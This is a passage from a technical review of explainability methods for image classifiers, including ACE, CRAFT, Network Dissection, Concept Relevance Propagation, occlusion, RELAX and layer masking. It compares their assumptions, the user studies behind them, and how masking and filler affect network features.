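ACE and CRAFT describe classes, while *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) presents two algorithms for explaining single decisions. One of them closely resembles the procedure used for the husky. It takes an important part of an image and searches the network's training images for the most similar part.

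They divide the picture into about 30 superpixels and pick the most important with LIME, a method that hides superpixels in random combinations. They then hide everything else, enlarge the chosen superpixel while keeping its proportions, and record its features at the layer just before the class scores. Next they take the 50 training pictures whose features are nearest to those of the whole test picture, and treat the superpixels of those pictures in the same way. The match is the superpixel s that minimises

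‖ω − z(s)‖, subject to m(s) > max(m) / β

Here ω is the feature vector of the test superpixel, and z(s) is the candidate's. m(s) is the class score the candidate gets by itself, before enlargement, and max(m) is the highest such score in the same training picture. With β = 2, for instance, a candidate needs more than half the score of the best superpixel in its picture. The search for the husky's superpixels had no such condition, so it could have selected a part with no influence on the class.

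In practice the condition doesn't exclude much. To choose β, Kenny and colleagues hid the eligible superpixels in the training pictures, trained the network further, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from hiding random regions. The difference was largest when β was infinite, and they recommend that setting, which makes any superpixel with a positive score eligible. On a dataset of birds, accuracy was 45.86% with the eligible superpixels hidden and 61.55% with random regions hidden, so the eligible superpixels clearly mattered. On ImageNet the difference was much smaller, 65.68% against 68.41%, and the eligible superpixels covered about two thirds of the average picture.

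In another experiment, Kenny and colleagues tested the selected regions in two ways on 500 pictures from each dataset. Keeping only the selected superpixel gave high scores for the original class, often the highest of all the methods they compared. But on ImageNet, hiding only the selected superpixel lowered the score less than hiding a random region of the same size. They suggest this happened because a hidden superpixel leaves its outline behind, and because ImageNet pictures often contain several objects that support the class.

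Kenny and colleagues give the example of a zebra picture that a network classified as "fence". The algorithm matched patches of blue background and grass to similar patches in training pictures of fences, and they describe the training patches as the places from which the network learned these features. The background may well explain the error, but the method can't show where the network learned the features, because a search for the nearest features finds a similar patch without showing that it had any particular effect on the network's weights.

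### Tests with people

Ghorbani and colleagues ran two tests with 30 participants each. In the first, participants looked for the odd one out among six images. They answered 99% of the questions correctly when the images came from ACE's concepts and 97% when they came from concepts that people had labelled by hand. In the second, participants compared four segments of one concept with four random segments from the same class, and chose the concept as more meaningful in 95.6% of cases. When asked to describe it in one word, an average of 56% of participants used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

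ACE's concepts are clearly coherent, although ACE had already discarded the segments that fitted worst. But concepts can be coherent even when the network is untrained. CRAFT grouped crops mainly by colour when Fel and colleagues ran it on a network with random weights, and people could probably find the odd one out in those groups too.

Fel and colleagues also ran an odd-one-out test, with 73 volunteers, 36 of them experts in machine learning. Scores were lower than in ACE's test, so it may have been harder. Each question had five crops from the same class, one of which belonged to a different concept. The experts were right 70.19% of the time for concepts and 74.81% for sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The others scored 61.08% and 67.03% (p = 0.043). When shown a crop and asked to choose between its concept and its sub-concept, both groups preferred the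 sub-concept about three times out of four.

Their main study asked a more useful question, namely whether the pictures help people to predict what the network will do. Participants recruited online studied five pictures with the network's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without one. They did this three times. Fel and colleagues divided the average accuracy by that of people who had trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means no benefit. There were 84, 87 and 79 participants in the three tasks, in groups of 22 to 32. (The groups listed for the first task add up to only 76.)

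| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best saliency map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, crops only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, crops and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

In the first task, which used a classifier with a known bias, participants using CRAFT predicted 95.5% of its answers correctly by the third session, against 62.9% without explanations. In the leaves task the benefit was small, and the crops alone did no better than a good saliency map. In the fox task, which used pictures that are difficult for the network, no method showed a benefit. ACE and CRAFT both scored below 1 there, meaning that people did worse with the concepts than others had done without them. The participant numbers cover only ACE and CRAFT, which suggests that the saliency-map and no-explanation scores come from an earlier study. If so,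 some of the differences may reflect different participants.

Kenny and colleagues recruited 163 people to test their other algorithm, rather than the superpixel one. The tested algorithm takes the region from the network's own grid and draws a box around it. Participants rated 24 misclassifications from 1 (strongly disagree that the label is correct) to 5, half of them with a box and half without. Every picture came with a similar training picture.

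At most, the boxes made a few debatable labels seem slightly more reasonable. The first reliable difference in the results (1.93 against 1.77, p = 0.03) is between two sets of pictures that both had boxes, so it cannot show what the boxes do. The better evidence comes from an unplanned analysis of four pictures that people found ambiguous, such as a pot pie decorated with lemons that the network had labelled "lemon". Boxes raised the average rating for these pictures from 2.83 to 3.04 (p = 0.036 on a one-tailed test; a two-tailed p would have been about 0.07). Kenny and colleagues report no such effect for the clear errors or for the ambiguous pictures in the other set.

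### Newer segments and less filler

Recent work has mostly replaced SLIC with trained segmentation models, which outline objects and their parts. HU-MCD, for example, clusters the features of these segments. According to *ConceptScope* (2025), which proposes a rival method, HU-MCD's concepts tend to be coarse, such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", and it has difficulty with textures, colours and subtypes of an object.

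Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, reverse the order of ACE. They start from a list of phrases that describe a class, such as "floppy ears", and have a segmentation model find each one in the pictures. In convolutional networks they also avoid grey filler. The outline of the segment passes through the network along with the picture, and each layer keeps only the values that derive from pixels inside it. At the first convolutional layer alone, the average of neighbouring pixels fills a narrow border. A concept's direction is then

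(average features of its segments) − (average features of other concepts' segments)

Elisha and colleagues report that their method was more faithful to the network and produced higher-quality concepts than earlier methods across three datasets and five networks.

Because ConEx starts from words, it can't list a pattern that has no name. It also filters its concepts by how well they jointly cover the object itself. This filter would penalize snow as a concept for huskies, even though snow may be what the user needs to know about. ACE had no such filter and found the basketball jerseys.

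Another approach is to change the classifier. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) describes a network that encodes each segment separately, scores it for every class and combines the scores with learned weights. The explanation is more reliable because each segment's contribution to the decision is part of the calculation. But it explains only the new network, and anyone who wants to understand an existing classifier still has to work with whole images.

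### From many pictures to one

The main attraction of all these methods is that they produce a picture people can name. A single matched region can also be named, but less reliably. In the naming test for ACE, people saw four segments and the pictures they came from, and still only 56% agreed on the word. A single crop of a husky's head could equally be named "dog", "fur" or "dark patch on white", with no other examples to narrow it down.

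Another argument for running a region through the network is that it needs no gradients, which Fel and colleagues describe as noisy in large networks. The argument applies fully to the husky's superpixels, but less well to ACE, which needs gradients for its importance scores, and to the maps CRAFT usually uses to locate a concept in a picture.

The strongest evidence for a match is that it repeats across photographs, which a single region cannot show. Suppose an unrelated superpixel has a 2% chance of passing for a good match. If a photograph has 50 such superpixels and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The same kind of content is much less likely to rank first by chance in dozens of photographs. Repetition cannot, however, rule out a match that recurs for some other reason, as the asphalt did under the police vans, or as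 the grey filler might around every segment.

Hada and colleagues could have repeated their search on the husky pictures in their dataset to find out whether the best-matching superpixels usually come from the dog.

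## Locating a feature within the whole image

The network processed each superpixel alone, surrounded by filler, a form in which it never receives them when it classifies a photograph. This would be a problem even if the best-matching superpixels had always come from the dog. Other methods start from the complete photograph. Some use the network's structure to locate a feature, either from its position in the feature map or by tracing connections back to the pixels. Others hide parts of the photograph and record how the features change.

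### Feature maps and labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, wanted to find out whether a single filter responds to something that people have a word for. This requires pictures with a label for every pixel, so they merged five existing datasets into one. The result, Broden, has labels for scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. They test each filter in four steps:

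1. Run all the pictures through the network and collect every value in the filter's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these values exceed.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its picture, placing each value at the centre of its receptive field, and keep the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the remaining region with the labelled regions for each concept.

The score for a filter and a concept is the intersection over union:

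IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them)

with both counts summed over the pictures. A filter counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts qualify, the highest score decides. This is a low bar, since two regions of 100 pixels each pass if they share only 8. It is still well above chance. The filter's region covers about 0.5% of the total area, so a region of that size in random places would score about 0.005 at most.

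To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 pictures per filter with the strongest regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. The network was AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which they had trained to recognise places. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written, compared with 37% and 82% in the first layer. These percentages cover only the filters that people could interpret, which were 194 of 256 in the last layer and 57 of 96 in the first. A filter also scores badly if it responds to something that Broden has no label for, even if it does so consistently.

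Bau and colleagues also used the rotation test, which Hada and colleagues later applied to their trees, to mix the 256 filters of the last layer. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, which supports locating single features rather than arbitrary mixtures of them.

This approach leaves the picture intact and takes little compute, because it only runs each picture forward through the network. It also bases each label on many pictures instead of one. But the score only measures whether a filter's high values and a labeled object occur in the same place, not what caused the values. If the values are high wherever Broden labels a dog, the dog's pixels may have produced them, or the grass around the dog may have contributed. The method also assumes that positions in the filter's grid of values match positions in the image, which can be false. Class activation maps, which add up feature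 maps using one class's weights, rely on the same assumption.

This approach would need no search when applied to the husky mask. One could sum the kept features at each of the 16 grid positions, leaving out the mask's constants, and overlay the result on the photograph. Each position would correspond to a block of 16 × 16 pixels in the 64 × 64 input, so the location would be crude.

### Superpixels drawn from the network's features

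SLIC draws its boundaries without using the network. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) proposes replacing it with Neuro-Activated Superpixels, a method that uses the network's feature maps. It enlarges the maps from several layers to the size of the image, so that every pixel has a list of feature values from each layer. It scales each layer's list to unit length and divides it by the number of filters plus one, so that layers with many filters do not dominate. K-means then groups the pixels into K clusters by their combined lists, and each connected piece of a cluster is a superpixel.

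The choice of layers matters as much as K. The boundaries follow edges and changes of colour when only the first layer is used, but follow objects and parts when deeper layers are used. Boubekki and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a person and a car from STL-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, none of which is for people. SLIC separates parts of the person from the rest, while the new method, with five clusters from the last three layers, puts her in the same superpixel as the wheels. They conclude that the person is not relevant to the network's decision.

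The clustering doesn't fully support that conclusion. With ten clusters, the person gets her own superpixel. K-means also gives different results from different random starts, so two of the paper's figures divide the same car photograph differently under the same settings. More importantly, the clustering treats all features alike, ignoring the weights the classifier gives them. The reconstruction in CRAFT had the same weakness.

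Boubekki and colleagues clustered the features of all the bird pictures together, and one cluster covered heads, tails, long feathers and eyes, as well as a watermark in one picture. They then measured how much importance existing saliency maps gave it. In correctly classified pictures, one method gave the cluster an average of 0.328, compared with 0.182 for the other clusters, while another gave it 0.367, compared with 0.428. The network clearly separates this cluster from the background, but whether it appears more important than the others depends on the saliency method.

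Superpixels of this kind would be better candidates for the husky search than colour-based ones, because a multicoloured dog could stay within one superpixel. The search would still have to run each superpixel through the network on its own.

### Tracing a filter back to pixels

A feature map shows where a feature is high, which can differ from where it matters for the class. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, found four filters in a VGG network that respond to buttons and keys, in partly overlapping areas of a picture. Two of them respond mostly to round buttons and count in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop computer". A third, which responds to keyboard keys, does the opposite. The fourth contributes little to either class but is important for "typewriter keyboard". A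 heatmap of the features' values would show all four similarly.

Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), builds on an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. The older technique starts from a class score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share in the same way until it reaches the pixels. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, its input i receives

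R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the input's value times its weight, and zⱼ is the sum of these products over all the inputs. Suppose the products are 4, 3 and −1, which add up to 6, and the unit has a relevance of 3. The inputs then receive 2, 1.5 and −0.5. These shares again add up to 3, so no relevance disappears on the way down.

CRP adds a step at a chosen layer, where it sets the relevance of every filter except the one under study to zero before continuing down to the pixels. This produces a map of the pixels through which the filter supported or opposed the class. The step resembles a feature mask, but it changes the backward calculation rather than the features. CRP can also keep several units at once, so it could handle all the features in the husky mask in about one backward pass.

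Achtibat and colleagues also use superpixels, but only to add up relevance. In a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, they summed each filter's relevance over the pixels of each superpixel and recorded which filters had the highest totals. Filters for a red spot and for black eyes ranked highest at the head, and two filters for dots ranked highest over most of the upper body. The red-spot filter ranked second in part of the tail, where the feathers have a red stripe. Each superpixel is scored within the whole image, so the method needs no filler and leaves the surroundings unchanged.

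The method also revealed a feature that someone looking at a single photograph would have misread. In a picture of a safe, several filters had high relevance on a watermark across the middle. Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant of these filters to zero, one after another, and found that they had helped the prediction but were not decisive. One of them was also relevant for similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops and can openers, and for a puma's whiskers and a spider's web.

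A user study gives some support for the maps. Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations and judged whether the border had affected the prediction, with 25 people for each kind of explanation. Those who saw CRP's maps and example pictures recognised an effect 89.1% of the time and correctly ruled one out 72.6% of the time. The figures were 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, and 53.7% and 49.7% for integrated gradients, which is close to guessing. Yet the people who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, and participants rated CRP's explanations the least clear, so how convincing people find a map is poor evidence of its accuracy.

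Dividing credit in proportion to zᵢⱼ is reasonable, but CRP by itself changes no pixels, so its map could differ from what would happen if one changed. Zeroing the filters in the safe example is a real intervention, but it tests the filters' effect on the class, not the link from the filters back to the watermark.

### Receptive fields in place of crops

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán keep the sparse oblique tree of the husky study but replace its crop and superpixels with a map of where the features get their input. The sizes and spacing of the filters determine each feature's receptive field exactly. They build the map for one node of the tree at a time:

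D(p) = |w₁| r₁(p) + … + |wₙ| rₙ(p)

Here wⱼ is the node's weight for feature j, and rⱼ(p) is 1 if pixel p lies in that feature's receptive field and 0 otherwise. If a node has two non-zero weights, 2 and −1, a pixel in both receptive fields has a density of 3, a pixel in only the first has 2, a pixel in only the second has 1, and all other pixels have 0.

The network is LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and the pictures come from Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of clothes, shoes and bags. The last convolutional layer has 16 maps of 5 × 5 positions, or 400 features. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also changed the training of the tree. With a single penalty on the weights, the nodes near the top keep far more weights than those near the leaves. They multiply the penalty at each node by

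(number of training images that reach the node)^α

so that α = 0 gives the old algorithm, and α = 1 applies the same pressure per image everywhere. Their best tree uses α = 1. It has 12 leaves and a test error of 11.7%, about one percentage point worse than the network's.

One node of this tree separates sneakers from bags with only 32 of the 400 features. The receptive fields with the largest positive weights and the peak of the density map are in the top left of the picture, where a bag usually has a corner, while a sneaker has empty space above its front. Other nodes have similarly plausible maps. For example, the map for the node that separates trousers from T-shirts peaks around the gap between the trouser legs.

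Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán then used the map to correct a mistake. The network and the tree had both classified an oddly shaped bag as a sneaker. The bag lacked the usual corner at the top left, and when the researchers drew that corner in, both models classified the picture as a bag.

This edit is better evidence of use than anything in the husky figure, because it changes one place in an otherwise intact picture and the original network's output changes too. But the edit covers only one picture, with no comparison in which the same amount of ink is drawn somewhere else. The node also handles an unusual group of bags. Earlier nodes have already sent most of the 6,000 bags elsewhere, so of the 6,439 training images that reach this node, 6,080 end up at the sneaker leaf and 359 at the bag leaf. The top-left corner may be decisive for these few bags without being the network's main way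 of recognising a bag.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán call the maps much more objective than saliency maps. They are right where the density is zero, since a pixel outside every receptive field cannot affect the node. High density is weaker evidence that a pixel does affect it, because a feature with a large weight may be zero in a particular picture, and a feature usually depends more on some pixels of its receptive field than on others. The map also comes from the node's weights alone, so it is identical for every picture. This matters little in Fashion MNIST, where the shoes all face the same way and fill the frame, but it matters more for huskies, which can appear anywhere in a photograph.

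Depth is also an obstacle. In the standard 16-layer VGG network, a feature in the last convolutional layer has a receptive field 196 pixels wide, but the husky network's input is only 64 pixels wide. If the husky network has the same design, every receptive field in that layer covers the whole image and every density map is flat.

### Hiding one region, then many

Methods that read a location from the network's structure infer what a change to the picture would do. Occlusion makes the change. Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NEM-U*, trace it to Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2014 moved a rectangle across an image and monitored the network. For a feature j and a region r, the quantity of interest is

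drop = zⱼ(whole picture) − zⱼ(picture with r hidden)

For a feature mask, one can add up the drops of all the kept features. A square 32 pixels wide moving across a 224 × 224 picture in 16-pixel steps has 13 × 13 = 169 positions, each requiring one run through the network.

In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) give the main argument for hiding parts of the image. This approach defines a region's importance as the effect that hiding it has on the output. They argue that most methods that work backwards from the output do not start by defining importance, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the highlighted regions have any effect. Some of those methods even give the same map whichever output they are supposed to explain.

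Apart from the effects of the filler, hiding one region at a time has the weakness that it misses regions that do the same work, such as a muzzle and a patch of snow that would each produce the feature alone. Random combinations solve part of this problem. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, hide many random parts of the picture at once and compare the resulting feature vector with that of the full picture. The importance of the pixel in row i and column j is

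Rᵢⱼ = E[ s(h, h̄) · Mᵢⱼ ]

Here h is the feature vector of the full picture, h̄ is the feature vector of the picture under a random mask M, and s is their cosine similarity. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if the mask leaves pixel (i, j) visible, 0 if it hides the pixel, and between 0 and 1 at a soft edge. E is the average over masks.

Suppose a picture has three regions, the muzzle, the snow and the sky, and each is visible in half of the masks, independently of the others. Let the similarity be 1 if the muzzle or the snow is visible and 0 otherwise. The muzzle and the snow each score 0.5, because each is visible half the time and the similarity is then always 1. The sky scores 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, although it has no effect on the similarity. A RELAX score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores in the same picture. The order of the scores is still correct if the masks either show or hide each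 pixel and show all pixels equally often, because the scores then rank pixels by how much the average similarity falls when each is hidden. That fall is 0.5 for the muzzle and the snow and 0 for the sky.

Wickstrøm and colleagues chose cosine similarity partly because it needs no settings and partly because earlier research suggested that the direction of a feature vector carries its meaning. Cosine similarity ignores the vector's length, so a region that only makes the features stronger would not affect the score. To use RELAX on a feature mask, one would apply the mask to both vectors before comparing them, but leave out the mask's constants because they would make any two vectors look alike.

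Each picture requires 3,000 random masks, which start as 7 × 7 grids and grow into smooth patterns. Wickstrøm and colleagues derive how many masks guarantee an error below t with probability 1 − δ:

N ≥ −ln(δ/2) / (2t²)

The RELAX paper states that 3,000 masks keep the error below 0.01 with a probability of 0.99. By the paper's formula, 3,000 masks guarantee only an error below about 0.03 at that probability, and guaranteeing 0.01 would take about 26,500. The true error may well be smaller, but small differences between neighbouring pixels may still be unreliable. RELAX also estimates each pixel's uncertainty from how much its similarity scores vary, and a variant called U-RELAX removes the uncertain pixels.

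In tests on two datasets of photographs, RELAX located objects better than three methods based on gradients. When the network had learned from labelled pictures, RELAX's highest-scoring pixel fell on an object in 72.6% of the pictures from one dataset, compared with 67.1% for the best alternative. The alternatives were simple adaptations that average the gradients of all the features, so positive and negative gradients can cancel out. The test also scores maps by whether they find objects, so it would penalise a map that correctly showed a network relying on snow. In another study, 13 people chose their preferred explanation for each of ten pictures, and 108 of the 130 votes went to RELAX or U-RELAX, but the border study showed that a preferred explanation is not necessarily accurate.

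To avoid thousands of runs per picture, Møller and colleagues train a second network to predict the mask. Training rewards small masks whose visible part has nearly the same feature vector as the full picture, and discourages masks that hide only part of an object. For the husky, one would train the second network on the masked features. A predicted mask can be wrong, but one can check it with one extra run by comparing the feature vectors.

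### Searching for the smallest region

Møller and colleagues look for a small region that preserves the features, which amounts to a search for a sufficient region. Two other methods run such a search separately for each picture. In *Multiple Dynamic Masks*, which Peng, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *MDM*, introduced, the search minimises

( f(X) − f(M·X) )² + λ · (average size of the mask's entries)

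where f is any chosen activation in the network, X is the picture and M is a mask with values between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the activation at its original value, and the second hides as much as possible.

Peng and colleagues repeat the search with grids of different sizes and add up the masks. In a 224 × 224 image, each cell of a 4 × 4 grid covers 56 × 56 pixels, which is enough for the network to recognise something but too coarse to trace an outline. An 8 × 8 grid is finer, but each cell contains less for the network to recognise. The summed mask is a compromise between the two, and a threshold removes its weakest parts.

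They also prove that more important regions get higher mask values, on the assumption that separate regions contribute independently:

I(z₁ + z₂) = I(z₁) + I(z₂)

where I(z) is the contribution of region z to the activation. A feature that responds to dark fur against white ground breaks this assumption, because the fur and the snow contribute nothing alone and everything together. The search might still find both regions, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

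Fong and colleagues avoid λ, which has no natural value. They fix the visible area at a fraction *a* of the picture, blur the hidden pixels, and search for the mask of that size that gives the largest response. They report the smallest area whose response reaches a target, such as the response to the full picture. The masks must be smooth, because an unrestricted search tends to find strange patterns that exploit flaws in the network. Their default search takes 1,600 steps for each of six areas, or 9,600 steps per picture.

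In a photograph of a porcupine, about 15% of the picture gives a higher class score than the whole. Blurring the best 20% and leaving the rest lowers the score to about that of a completely blurred picture. The porcupine's region is thus both sufficient and necessary for the class score, and a search by resemblance cannot establish both. Across ImageNet's validation pictures, larger masks gave scores at least as high as smaller ones in 98.45% of cases, up to the area whose score matched the full picture's. This is consistent with the ladybug example, in which restoring more pixels changed the classification to newt, because the search picks the most favourable pixels at every size.

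Fong and colleagues define the response broadly enough to include a single feature inside the network, though the image masks they show are for class scores. They also search one layer of GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, for the smallest set of filters that preserves the class score of a given picture. In their example, 25 of the 528 filters were enough. This set is a feature mask taken directly from the network without a tree, but it applies to one picture instead of every picture. To display it, they multiply each feature map by its value in the mask, add up the results and lay the sum over the picture. They therefore locate the filters by reading the grid, and the hiding experiments support only the choice of filters.

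### Patch heatmaps in vision transformers

A vision transformer has patches in place of convolutional feature maps. It cuts a 224 × 224 picture into, for example, 14 × 14 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and computes a vector for each. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes information from all the patches into each vector. The entries of these vectors are often hard to name, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a patch's vector v as a longer list u:

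u = ReLU(Wv + b), with v ≈ Du + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c so that u reproduces v accurately with very few non-zero entries. Each entry of u is a new feature that mixes the layer's outputs rather than being the output of one neuron. The feature's heatmap shows its value at every patch, laid over the picture like an enlarged feature map.

*ConceptScope* (2025), which found HU-MCD's concepts too coarse, gets its own concepts from a sparse autoencoder and checks whether their heatmaps line up with meaningful regions of the picture. Network Dissection uses the same kind of check, which has the same limit. A heatmap can cover the dog neatly, matching how people divide the picture, even when attention has brought information from the snow into the dog's patches. Boubekki and colleagues found a different problem when they clustered the features of a vision transformer. The resulting segments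 had many more artefacts than those from convolutional networks.

A stricter check would be to hide the patches that the heatmap highlights, record whether the feature's activation falls, and then hide an equal number of other patches for comparison. Setting the feature to zero measures the feature's effect on the class prediction, not its location.

### Assumptions, costs and claims

The costs in the table are per picture, once any training is complete.

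| Approach | Main assumption | Cost | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops or superpixels run alone | A region keeps its features outside the picture | One run per region | Resemblance, and sufficiency with a threshold |
| Feature maps, Neuro-Activated Superpixels, patch heatmaps | Grid positions match image positions | One run, plus any clustering | Resemblance |
| Receptive-field density | The same content appears in the same place in every picture | Almost none | None of the three alone, but it rules out pixels with zero density |
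| Concept Relevance Propagation | The backward rule shares out credit correctly | One forward and one backward pass | Use, if the rule is right |
| Occlusion | The filler has no effect, and regions do not replace each other | One run per position | Use |
| RELAX | The filler has no effect, and direction matters more than strength | 3,000 runs | Use, on average over random masks |
| Multiple Dynamic Masks, extremal perturbations | The filler has no effect, and the search finds the best mask | Often thousands of steps | Sufficiency, and use if the search hides the region instead |

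## Does a region keep its features when it is cut out of the image?

The search for the husky's superpixels compared a target from the whole photograph with the features of superpixels run through the network alone. If cutting out a superpixel changes its features, the right part of the picture can score badly and the wrong part can score well.

### What changes when a region is isolated

The most obvious thing a region loses when it is cut out is its surroundings. The receptive fields in VGG's last convolutional layer are so large that nearly any feature of a small region might change when the rest of the picture is removed. In practice, the middle of a receptive field seems to influence a feature most. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) describes an experiment that replaced each 16 × 16 patch of a picture with the patch whose features were most similar, or with the average of the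 five most similar patches. Bicycle tyres and the parts of a cat's face reappeared in the right places, even though each network feature drew on an area much larger than the patch.

The filler adds features of its own. For example, a filter with the weights 1 and −1 outputs 0 inside a patch of snow where every pixel has the value 0.9. If grey filler with the value 0.5 starts at the right edge of the patch, the filter outputs 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 there, so the network processes a vertical edge that was not in the photograph. Even the flat part of the filler can produce features above zero.

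Enlarging a segment, as ACE and Kenny and colleagues both do, changes its scale and texture. If a hair grows from 2 to 8 pixels wide, a 3 × 3 filter that used to span it now fits inside it. *Cross-convolutional-layer Pooling for Image Recognition* (2015) describes the wider problem as a mismatch in style between the images a network learned from and the regions it later receives.

Moving a region changes which features respond. Suppose one filter in the husky network responds to the dog's head with a 5 in the second cell of the top row of its 4 × 4 map, and with 0 elsewhere. If the head shifts 16 pixels to the right, the 5 moves to the third cell. The feature vector counts each cell as a separate feature, so the cosine similarity between the old and new values is 0, even though the filter responds to the head just as strongly. CRAFT avoids this by averaging each map over its positions. A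 feature mask that keeps some positions and drops others is still affected by the shift.

### Missingness bias

Missingness bias is the part of a network's response to removed pixels that comes from how they were removed, rather than from the loss of their content. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured it on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They removed more and more patches of 16 × 16 pixels from each picture, in random order, most important first, or least important first. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50 and left them out of the input for ViT-S.

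Patches can be left out of a transformer's input, but not a convolutional network's, because a transformer processes its patch vectors as a set of any size. Each vector includes the patch's position, so the remaining patches keep their original positions, and nothing replaces the missing ones.

When half of each picture was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the transformer's stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least important patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones. The transformer's predictions either stayed the same or changed to a related class. For one picture of a flatworm, the transformer predicted "flatworm"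 or "sea slug", while ResNet-50 predicted "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling".

These results are about predictions, but matching a region depends on its features. The network computes its prediction from the features by a fixed calculation, so if the prediction changes, the features must have changed too. Features can also change a good deal without changing the predicted class, so counting changed predictions probably understates the problem for matching.

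Two of the additional experiments by Jain and colleagues more closely resemble the husky search. One used VGG-16, and the other removed 50 SLIC superpixels from pictures divided into more than 130. Both gave similar results. The husky figure hides much more of the picture, about 97%, because it shows only three superpixels out of 100. The bias was smaller for very large patches. Enlarging a rectangular crop to fill the input avoids filler altogether, but still changes the region's scale and position.

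The two networks in this comparison differ in more than how they handle missing patches. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the transformer too, it still did much better than ResNet-50, though not as well as when they left the patches out. So part of the difference comes from the type of network. A cleaner test would compare removal methods on the same network.

### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran this test. Their method, layer masking, makes an existing convolutional network process only the visible part of a picture, without retraining. A mask m, with 1 for visible and 0 for hidden, travels through the network beside the feature maps x. For a layer g, the calculation is

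(x, m) → ( g(Pad(x, m)), MaxPool(m) )

Pad first sets the hidden cells to zero. It then fills the hidden cells next to the visible area with the average of their visible neighbours, moves outwards by one cell and repeats, until the border is as wide as the layer's filter. For example, a hidden cell whose visible neighbours are 6, 7 and 8 gets 7 instead of 0, which avoids a sudden jump in values at the edge of the visible area. The layer then runs as usual. MaxPool marks an output cell as visible if at least one of the cells it came from was visible. The next layer discards the old border and makes a new one.

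Balasubramanian and Feizi tested the method by hiding superpixels in random order. The table gives the average accuracy as the hidden share of the image rises from 0% to 100%.

| Network | Black fill | Grey fill | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.347 | 0.418 | 0.542 |
| AlexNet | 0.215 | 0.302 | 0.424 |
| DenseNet | 0.351 | 0.423 | 0.469 |
| ResNet-50, trained with grey patches | 0.498 | 0.687 | 0.585 |
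| EfficientNet | 0.559 | 0.692 | 0.549 |

With square patches, the ordinary ResNet-50 gained more, rising from 0.240 with grey fill to 0.577. It still classified more than 70% of pictures correctly with half of the patches gone. The network and the remaining pixels are the same in each comparison, so this is strong evidence that the filler caused many of the errors that Jain and colleagues saw. ResNet-50 also did worse when grey patches were in random places (0.240) than when they covered the most important parts first (0.374), which supports the same conclusion because scattered patches look more like a maze.

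Most of layer masking's gain over grey fill comes from padding the border with neighbours' values. When Balasubramanian and Feizi padded with zeros instead, the average over all their tests fell from 0.560 to 0.450, compared with 0.440 for grey fill. The best choice depends on the network. Grey fill worked better than layer masking for the two networks in the last rows of the table, both of which were trained on images with grey patches.

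The method would suit the husky search, since F contains only the kinds of layer it was designed for. But the area marked as visible grows by one cell in every direction at each 3 × 3 layer. If the husky network has the standard 16-layer design, its last three convolutional layers work on the 4 × 4 grid, and together they spread a region that starts in one corner cell across the whole grid. All the features would then count as visible, including some that come mostly from padding.

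A more recent method of this kind sets features to zero at chosen points in the network if all of their inputs come from the hidden area. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, prove that the method leaves the network's output unchanged when nothing is hidden, and they point out that layer masking does not guarantee this. They also show that fill colours can mislead. In one example, they searched a photograph of a platypus for the smallest set of pixels that a network still classifies as "platypus". The set included part of the animal when they used their own method, but not when they used any of the fill colours they tried. They acknowledge that values along the edge of the region still mix visible and hidden input, which no rule can separate.

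### Information in the outline of a mask

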